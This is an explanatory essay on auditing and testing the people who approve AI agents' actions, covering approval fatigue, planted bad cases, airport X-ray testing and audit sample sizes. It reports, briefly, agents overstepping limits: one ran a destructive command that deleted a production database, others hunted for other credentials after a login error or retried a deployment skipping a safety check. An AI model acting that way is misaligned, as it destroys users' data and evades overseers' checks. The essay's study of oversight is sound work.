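# Does auditing human overseers keep their approvals honest?

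## What an audit of approvals is and how it could work

An audit of approvals is a review of a sample of past decisions to approve something. The practice is older than AI. For example, a supervisor rechecks some of the benefit claims a caseworker has passed, or a senior radiologist rereads some of the scans a colleague has signed off. It now matters for AI because organisations ask people to approve what AI models write and what AI agents do. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using other software. The hope is that people will decide more carefully if they know someone may review their decisions. Whether they do depends on what goes wrong in a careless approval and what the audit does about it.

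### One command and its audit

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes one such decision. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform started to build duplicates of existing infrastructure. He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Partway through, the agent displayed a message that it would run "terraform destroy" instead, because that would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this looked logical and let the command run. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile unpacked an archive from the old computer and put in place an older state file that listed the live database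 of an online course platform. The command deleted two and a half years of student submissions, which Amazon's support staff restored a day later from a surviving copy.

Grigorev consented by not stepping in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mode that was then Claude Code's default, in which the program asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Suppose he had worked in that mode at a company that audits approvals, and had clicked yes. A week later, an auditor draws this approval from the month's log. According to Anthropic's documentation, the log records the time of each permission decision, the tool, the answer, and whether a person or a setting gave it. But logging is off until somebody switches it on, and Spencer Niemi notes in a guide for the software company Elastic that it leaves out the user's prompts and the details of each command by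 default. If the company had switched logging on but kept the other defaults, the auditor would learn only that Grigorev accepted some shell command at about eleven at night.

With fuller logging, the auditor can read the command and the messages around it, and can see that the archive was unpacked shortly before. The command clearly should not have gone ahead, and Grigorev could have known this, since a Terraform plan for the deletion would have listed the course database. He weighed the agent's reason but did not ask for the plan. The company can then restore the database, hold the lapse against him, or show him what he missed. In the real case, Grigorev drew the lesson on his own, and he now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself. One aim of an audit is to bring about that change of habit with less damage.

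### Approvals, mistakes and honesty

Grigorev is the approver in this story, the person who must consent to an action, output or decision before it goes ahead. An audit is a later examination of a sample of an approver's decisions, and the auditor is the person or system that carries it out. This differs from the checking that users of agents already do, in which they inspect the agent's work themselves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that reviewing an agent's finished work was one of four forms of oversight, along with setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent and watching it run.

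An approver can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful approval lets through an item that the approver should have stopped, and a wrongful rejection stops one that should have gone ahead. How often each can occur depends on the base rate, which is the share of submitted items that the approver should stop. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 items, with a base rate of 2 percent and an approver who checks with moderate success.

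| | Good items (980) | Bad items (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Approver says yes (982) | 970 correct approvals | 12 wrongful approvals |
| Approver says no (18) | 10 wrongful rejections | 8 correct rejections |

This approver decides 978 of the 1,000 items correctly. A rubber stamp, meaning an approver or auditor who passes nearly everything without checking it, would get 980 right by approving all 1,000. Counting correct decisions is misleading here because it gives wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections the same weight. Compared with the rubber stamp, the checking approver prevents eight wrongful approvals but adds ten wrongful rejections, so checking is better if a wrongful approval does more than 1.25 times the damage of a wrongful rejection. The ratio is far higher than that when a wrongful approval loses a database and a wrongful rejection means repeating a request.

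*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, and the table is the standard one from that field. An audit that samples only approvals covers only the upper row, so it can find some of the 12 wrongful approvals but none of the ten wrongful rejections. It also cannot establish the approver's catch rate (here 8 out of 20), which requires both rows.

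By approving an action, an approver reports having checked it and decided that it may go ahead. The approval is honest if the approver really made that check. A developer who reads a command carefully but misjudges it has still approved it honestly. Someone who approves without checking does so dishonestly, even though nearly all of their approvals will be correct at a base rate of 2 percent. Grigorev's consent falls somewhere between, since he considered the agent's argument but did not look at what the command would delete. An auditor who scores only outcomes will mostly miss dishonest approvals, because most of them do no harm.

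### Why people approve what they should stop

Bad approvals have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies. The approver may not be paying attention, may lack the skill or information to judge, or may have an interest in saying yes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make a similar division in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where the requirements for an effective overseer include self-control (the ability to keep one's attention on the task and act on one's decision), "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation) and fitting intentions. They also include causal power, the ability to change what happens. Someone without that power is hardly an approver, even if they officially hold the role.

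Inattention is not always the overseer's fault. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Lack of information is easy to mistake for inattention, because both lead to quick approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal what that code does. The paper draws on 290 reports about agents and files. The approval step played a part in 105 of them, and in 31 of those the problem was that the prompt showed the command but not its effects. An approver may also lack the skill to spot a problem. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel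 versions of a code base), and the agent started deleting the copies on the shared server. An approver must know the difference between a local and a remote branch to see what is wrong with that. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three cases, in which the relevant cue may be absent, present but overlooked, or noticed but misread.

The user of an agent nearly always has an interest in approving its actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the same person wants the task done and has to police how the agent does it. They recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Employers can add to this interest through the productivity targets that Gaube and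 colleagues mention, which reward quick acceptance of what an AI system produces.

A wrongful approval can have several causes at once. Grigorev lacked a fact, was busy fetching files from another computer, and wanted the migration finished. The log entry would look the same whichever of these led him to approve, so the auditor cannot work out what to fix from a verdict of "wrongful approval" alone.

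### Why approvers of AI work tire

People who approve the work of AI systems face many requests, few of them bad, from a source that is usually right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a developer makes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and that users approve 97 percent of requests, most of which probably concern safe and routine commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a filter that sends more actions to a human reviewer gives worse protection. A reviewer who gets five actions reads each with care, but one who gets hundreds is clicking through by the three-hundredth, so a malicious action late in the queue passes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability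 when responding to a US government consultation.

Approvers say much the same about themselves. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher.

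Behavioural data suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, it was sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments. The reviewers were also judging finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026)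 distinguishes this from approving an action in the middle of a job, where repeated warnings get less and less attention.

The difficulty of telling fatigue from well-founded trust is not limited to one dataset. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to pay attention to other things when a system is reliable, and that a long period without bad consequences leads to what the literature calls "learned carelessness". Whether checking is worth an approver's while depends partly on the consequences of not checking and how likely they are, and an audit can change both.

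Automated checks are replacing some of these approvals. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let an automated check decide on Claude Code's actions by default for individual and team subscribers. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining human approvals are likely to be fewer and more consequential, and a larger share of them are likely to involve actions that should be refused.

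### Correction, deterrence and learning

An audit could help in three ways. If the auditor finds a wrongful approval, someone could undo its effects. Audits could also deter carelessness in every case, because the approver knows the auditor may check any decision. Finally, the approver could learn from the auditor's verdicts and judge later cases better.

Correction works whatever caused the mistake, but it reaches few mistakes. If the auditor re-examines 5 percent of approvals (the audit rate), that covers 49 of the 982 in the table above. On average, those 49 will include 0.6 of the 12 wrongful approvals, leaving 11.4 uncorrected. Correction also comes too late when the action can't be undone. A developer can reverse a bad change to a program, but Grigorev got his data back only because a copy he could not see had survived.

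Deterrence could in principle affect all 1,000 items, provided that the approver knows about the audit beforehand, believes it would expose a skipped check, and cares about the result. It suits cases where the approver has an interest in saying yes, because it adds an opposing incentive. It can also reduce inattention, but only up to a point. A person can resolve to read every request, but Gaube and colleagues count the inability to stay vigilant through long passive monitoring among the fixed limits of human overseers, and no threat removes it. Deterrence does little about a lack of information unless the approver could get the information with some effort, for instance by opening a script before agreeing to run it. Deterrence can also have unintended effects. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. An audit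 that samples only approvals instead encourages overseers to reject requests, because nobody will question a rejection.

Learning from audits is the natural remedy for approvers who lack skill. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had met a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. Learning might also reduce inattention, because approvers grow careless when their mistakes have no bad consequences, and an audit finding is a bad consequence. But if 49 audited approvals include, on average, less than one bad approval, the approver will mostly hear that everything was fine and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. An approver with an interest in saying yes may learn only what auditors look for.

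These effects leave different traces, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. A list of errors that auditors found and fixed is evidence of correction but not of deterrence, and a long list suggests that the approvers were not deterred. A short list could mean careful approvers, good submissions or an auditor who accepts approvals without checking them. Detecting deterrence requires comparing approvers who expected an audit with approvers who did not, using decisions that no auditor touched and that were made before any verdict came back. Learning should appear only after the verdicts arrive and should outlast the audit, while deterrence should fade once people know that auditing has stopped.

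Suppose a company announces audits, sends every approver the auditor's comments, and counts fewer wrongful approvals three months later. It can't tell whether the threat of an audit or the comments caused the drop, so it doesn't know whether to keep the threat and stop paying for comments, or drop the threat and spend the money on training. Results for wrongful approvals with one cause are also a poor guide to those with another. If the prospect of an audit stops officials from passing inflated bills, those officials knew what they were passing and had a reason to pass it. A developer answering the three-hundredth approval prompt of the day may not know what is wrong with the request or have any motive to approve it wrongly.

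## Testing approvers with planted bad cases

An approver's record of yes and no answers does not show how many bad items there were to stop. To test the approver, an organisation can mix in items it knows to be bad with the real ones. The share of these planted cases that the approver stops is an estimate of the catch rate, which an audit of approvals alone cannot provide. Companies that pay people to rate AI outputs plant "golden questions" for the same purpose. Planted cases can also be used to test auditors.

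### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic infers from the 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone is not enough to establish that. In the table of 1,000 items above, the approver misses 12 of the 20 bad items, yet has an approval rate only 0.2 percentage points above a perfect approver's. If 3 percent of requests were bad, a perfect approver would approve 97 percent, but so would a user who refused 3 percent at random.

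Anthropic compares this figure with how often users reject the plans Claude presents before acting, which is 39 percent of the time. Users therefore don't accept everything Claude shows them. But people can reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach or forgot to mention something, and once they have agreed on a plan, they should find less to object to in the commands that carry it out. We would expect a gap like the one between 39 and 3 percent whether users were careless or sensible.

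The approval rate also covers only the requests that still reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate at 93 percent. Refusals may have fallen from 7 to 3 percent because users grew careless, the models improved, or a different mix of requests now reaches users.

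### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In the same August 2026 announcement, Anthropic published a planted-case study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in an environment used only for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command ran nothing harmful.

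The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of them. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those they saw after answering 50 or more prompts.

The testers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and someone who thinks the machine is disposable has no strong reason to refuse a command that would wipe it. A developer working on a live database would probably reject more of the dangerous commands. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and these testers still approved six out of seven.

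Since each tester saw only one planted case, the study gives a catch rate for the group but not for any individual. The result would be the same if one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or if everybody read one prompt in seven. An employer would need to find the careless approvers in the first case and change the job in the second. The drop from 17 to 5 percent also compares different people. Only a session with many prompts can have a planted case after the fiftieth, and testers who click quickly may get through more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop, but part of it could come from this difference in testers. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to plant the case, or how often testers refused harmless commands. The refusal rate matters because someone who refused every seventh prompt without reading it would have matched the group's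 catch rate.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The study appeared in the product announcement that made the automated check the default, and poor human performance at answering prompts strengthens the case for replacing people with that check. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against a biased count but not against the choice of a task that suits the product. A repeat on developers' own projects, by researchers with no commercial interest in the result, would be more useful than a larger sample.

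### Confidence is a poor guide

Two studies from 2026 suggest that asking approvers how carefully they check, though easier than planting bad cases, would produce misleading answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning one that the task's automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

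In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory tests, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect. One program, for example, ignored refunds it should have subtracted from a member's bill. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1 percent of silent defects and beginners fixed 16.7 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A missed case can therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of care. Time spent was more informative than confidence, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

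*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the third, participants looked for errors using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy hardly improved (by 0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than before. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, much as Grigorev accepted that "terraform destroy" would be cleaner.

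### Why people miss rare cases

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, four of every six tasks contained a defect. Defects are usually much rarer in the AI work that approvers review, which probably makes approvers worse at catching them. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that established the effect, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, baggage images and road hazards.

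Part of the explanation is that people give up sooner on each image when they expect to find nothing, and their minds also drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 participants' searches when 10 or 50 percent of displays held a target, and concluded that wandering attention was the main reason they missed the rare ones.

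The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed remedies, such as making people wait before they answer, or showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Another, filming people as they searched, is relevant to audits. Participants who were filmed found more targets overall, but rarity reduced their catches as much as it did without filming.

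These experiments concern visual search, whereas a permission prompt is a line or two of text that approvers don't have to search for. The effect may be weaker there, or have other causes. If it carries over, it complicates the method, because planting bad cases makes them more common. Suppose one request in 1,000 is genuinely bad and a tester plants bad cases in another 3 percent. Approvers then see bad requests about thirty times as often as they otherwise would, and the test measures their catch rate under those conditions.

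### Fake weapons in X-ray images

Airports plant cases on a large scale with a system called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it, and if not, staff inspect the bag. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few planted items must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

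Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many planted cases are needed to score a person fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 planted cases per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough for screeners to miss at least a tenth of them. That is enough for a first impression, but for decisions that affect a person's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

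The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of cases this would take. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from a reliability of 0.7 with 100 cases, a company would need about 170 cases to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If it planted cases in 3 percent of permission prompts, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see 100 planted cases after about 3,300 prompts, or seven working weeks. Reaching 390 would take about six months. These figures assume that developers differ from one another as much as screeners do, which nobody has established. They suggest that a company can measure a whole department's catch rate long before it can fairly rank the people in it.

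Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images tended to do better in these tests. An earlier study they cite found a modest correlation (0.31) in one analysis and none in a second data set. Researchers have also used planted images to track fatigue. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to catch fewer planted images after ten minutes. Catches fell by 2 percent at first and then faster.

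### Does planting make people more careful?

A planted bad case can measure how careful approvers are without making them more careful. Anthropic's study only measured care, because its testers did not know about the planted command. The best evidence that planting helps people catch more comes from four laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues, in which students searched for particular letters among similar ones. In the fourth, 81 students looked for a T or an O. Not counting planted targets, they found 68.7 percent of targets in an ordinary block of trials and 74.4 percent in a block with extra targets planted. Planting helped even when the students received no feedback on the planted targets. The researchers conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

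The improvement was mainly for the letter that appeared in most of the planted trials, where the catch rate rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. The rate for the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance, and in an earlier experiment there was no improvement for a letter that was never planted. By analogy, approvers at a company that planted only deletion commands might watch for deletions but still let an agent publish a password. Planted trials also made up a quarter of what the students saw in that block, far above the airports' 1 to 4 percent.

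Planting bad cases may lead approvers to wrongly reject more good ones. The students in these experiments almost never reported a letter that was not there, but the task was simple. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) summarises earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people catch more targets, and false alarms rose as well.

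*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a model that helps explain why planting might work. Suppose a defect takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of having found it grows with time spent looking but levels off. To keep down the total time spent checking items and dealing with defects, a reviewer should check each item for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q is the share of items they believe to be defective and q† is the share below which checking is not worth the time. In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, which puts q† at about 0.85 percent. A reviewer who believes that 1 percent of items are defective should spend less than a minute on each. If planted cases raise that belief to 4 percent, the best time is nearly eight minutes.

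In the model, an approver who knows that most of the bad items are planted has no reason to check harder unless the employer attaches a consequence to missing one, because missing a planted case does no damage. Airports do attach consequences, and they tell screeners that planted images are used to monitor them. Research cited by Becker and colleagues found that detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. That comparison cannot separate the effect of seeing more weapons from the effects of feedback and the threat of retraining, and the airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways.

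For people who oversee AI agents, the closest evidence is again from Dissanayake and colleagues. Halfway through, they showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 27.8 percent of silent defects before this and 51.4 percent after. One participant, who had expected to pass all three and failed one, began to suspect traps and checked more thoroughly. Every participant saw their results, though, so practice may explain some of the rise. In other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but if the pattern is real, a visible failure makes people more careful only until the next correct task, which will do little for someone who approves a hundred requests a day.

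### How to run a planted-case test

Good planted cases are based on actions that agents have actually attempted. To test its automated check, Anthropic collected 52 agent actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. Its incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials, and another that retried a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check. A tester can adapt such actions to the approver's project.

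The approver must be able to find out what is wrong with a planted case. If the prompt shows only "python3 setup.py" and the approver can't open the script, missing the danger isn't evidence of carelessness. It helps to plant some cases in which the danger is visible in the prompt and others in which the approver has to open a file. An approver who catches only the visible ones is reading the prompts but not investigating. Cases can also differ widely in difficulty. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another. Two departments' catch rates are therefore comparable only if both faced a similar mix of easy and hard cases. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threats that represents what screeners are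 supposed to find.

Planted cases should also be hard to recognise as planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners found 34 percent unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners rated 65 percent of images unrealistic when the system had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it had placed it in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, a command that has nothing to do with an AI agent's task would be easy to recognise as planted. A planted command should follow from what the agent has been doing, and appear in the usual window at an unpredictable moment. Small changes are easier to hide.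 *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), which has data from 917 students, describes putting bugs into AI-written code, mostly through small local edits that resembled mistakes the students might really meet.

A planted case must do no harm if the approver accepts it. For commands, Anthropic's method of changing only the displayed text works. For a document or a code change, the tester has to list what was planted and remove every item, whatever the approver decided. The real request should then come back, as the real bag does in airport screening tests, so that the approver doesn't lose work. The tester should also tell the approver soon that it was a test. Otherwise, a developer who caught the case may spend the afternoon investigating an agent that did nothing wrong. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss.

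Scoring approvers requires good items as well as bad ones, because an approver who rejects too readily would score well on bad items alone. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested eight AI models as reviewers of scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of the 47 that reached the review, also rejected 40 of the 69 harmless changes. For human approvers, ordinary requests can serve as the harmless items. When bad requests are rare, nearly all ordinary requests are good, so someone only has to check the few that the approver refused.

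Planted cases become less useful over time, because each round of feedback reveals some of them and colleagues tell each other about them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least 10 percent of the images every year. A team of twenty developers who share an office would need to replace theirs faster. If approvers catch old cases much more often than new ones of the same kind, the old ones have probably leaked.

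### Planted cases overstate detection

Even well-hidden planted cases tend to be easier to catch than real mistakes. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five AI models as code reviewers on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of problems found with the share of reported problems that were genuine. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the two sets. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones, and the researchers generated the answer key for the real ones automatically from the lines each fix altered.

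*RTLReviewBench* (2026) contains a fairer comparison. Twelve AI models reviewed planted bugs and real bugs made by language models in the same chip designs. They missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. The researchers suggest that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of answers drawn from databases, automated checks stopped between 70 and 100 percent of planted errors, depending on the kind. The score built on those checks stopped only 43.7 percent of the model's own wrong answers.

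All three studies tested AI reviewers, and the evidence for people is less direct. Airport screeners caught 88 percent of planted images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues expect them to catch fewer actual threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 percent of commands that were clearly dangerous. They might have stopped an even smaller share of subtler ones, though they might have stopped more if their own data had been at risk. A catch rate from planted cases is therefore safer for comparing groups, or the same group before and after a change, than for predicting how many real mistakes will get through. To estimate that number, an organisation has to re-examine approvals of real requests.

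## Choosing which approvals to re-check and how many

The number of approvals an organisation should re-check depends on what it wants to know. An organisation that audits a few hundred approvals will usually find at least one wrongful approval, even if only one in a hundred is wrongful. Measuring what share of one person's approvals are wrongful can take more than a thousand audits of that person's work. If a thousand audits were spread across a department instead, they would measure the department's error rate well but reveal little about any one approver.

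### The chance of drawing a wrongful approval

An auditor who re-examines a random 5 percent of an approver's 400 weekly approvals checks 20 a week. If 1 percent of the approvals are wrongful, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.99^20, or 82 percent, so the week's sample has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one wrongful approval. Over 13 weeks the auditor checks 260 approvals, and that chance rises to 93 percent. In general, the chance of sampling at least one wrongful approval is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate and n is the number of audits.

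These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrongful approval in the sample. If the auditor notices only a share d of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − dp)^n. If d is one half, the quarterly chance of detection falls from 93 to 73 percent. Halving the sample would have the same effect, so a company whose auditor misses half the wrongful approvals might gain as much from fuller logs or better training as from doubling the audit rate.

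Finding one wrongful approval is also a modest result, since this approver makes 52 of them in a quarter. On average the sample contains 2.6, and an auditor who misses half will notice 1.3. Each wrongful approval therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of being noticed, which is probably the figure that matters to an approver tempted to skip a check.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were q, a run of n clean audits would happen with probability (1 − q)^n. To rule out an error rate of q or more with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs enough clean audits to bring that probability down to 5 percent:

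(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − q) is about −q when q is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean audits (299 by the exact formula), or 15 weeks for the approver above. Conversely, n clean audits put an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90 percent confidence and 4.6 for 99 percent.

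Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth (2019), in *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, consider a wildlife shooting programme in which observers saw no non-fatal wounding among 28 animals. By the exact formula, the true wounding rate could still be as high as 10 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule of three for medical trials with more than 30 patients, adds that a finding of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. For the same reason, an auditor who notices only half of all wrongful approvals needs about 600 clean audits, not 300, to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

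Lijo uses the rule to work out how many of an AI system's drafts a reviewer must check before they can stop checking. In his example, the reviewer must check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no defects in any of them to show that the defect rate is below the 0.85 percent threshold.

The rule of three is a harsh test because it allows no errors. An approver with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 audits without an error. A fairer test would allow a few errors in a larger sample. Hampton and colleagues recommend that such a test have at least an 80 percent chance of passing someone who deserves to pass. Giving this approver that chance takes about 1,940 audits with up to 12 errors allowed, or nearly two years at 20 audits a week.

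### One approver or the whole programme

Estimating an error rate takes more audits than detecting a single error, especially when errors are rare. Hampton and colleagues give a formula for the sample size needed to keep the upper 95 percent confidence limit within a chosen distance of the true rate. It gives roughly 310 audits for a true rate of 5 percent and an upper limit of about 7.5 percent, and about 1,630 for a true rate of 1 percent and an upper limit of 1.5 percent.

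At 20 audits a week per approver, it would take 82 weeks to complete 1,630 audits of one approver, and by then the job and the AI system would probably have changed. A department of twenty such approvers would reach that total in just over four weeks, but the result would be an average for the department.

Breaking that average down by person is mostly misleading. Suppose all twenty approvers have an error rate of 1 percent, and the auditor examines 260 approvals from each of them in a quarter. Each approver then has a 7 percent chance of having no errors and a 12 percent chance of having five or more. The department can expect one or two approvers to look flawless and two or three to look like problem cases, even though all twenty are equally careful.

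The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over US veterans' benefits, audits on a similar scale. Each month, its quality reviewers check a random sample of the draft decisions its judges have signed. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a statement by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the sample includes about 137 cases under the old appeals rules and 164 under the new ones. The Board chose these sizes to estimate each month's accuracy rate to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, assuming 6,000 cases a month and accuracy of 90 percent under the old rules and 87.5 percent under the new.

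The standard formula for estimating a proportion comes close to both sample sizes. If p is the expected accuracy, e the margin of error and N the number of cases decided, then

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e², and n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and the second step reduces the sample slightly because the number of cases is finite. With p at 0.9 and e at 0.05, n₀ is 138 and n is 135, two short of the Board's figure. With p at 0.875, n₀ is 168 and n is 164, which matches. If the Board decided a million cases a month instead of 6,000, it would need only three or four more in each sample. Pooling twelve months narrows the margin of error to about 1.5 points.

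For the Board as a whole, this works well. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 new-rule drafts, or 8.1 percent. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 new-rule decisions contained an error, unless judges corrected it before the decision went out. (Measuring errors is not the same as reducing them, and Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.)

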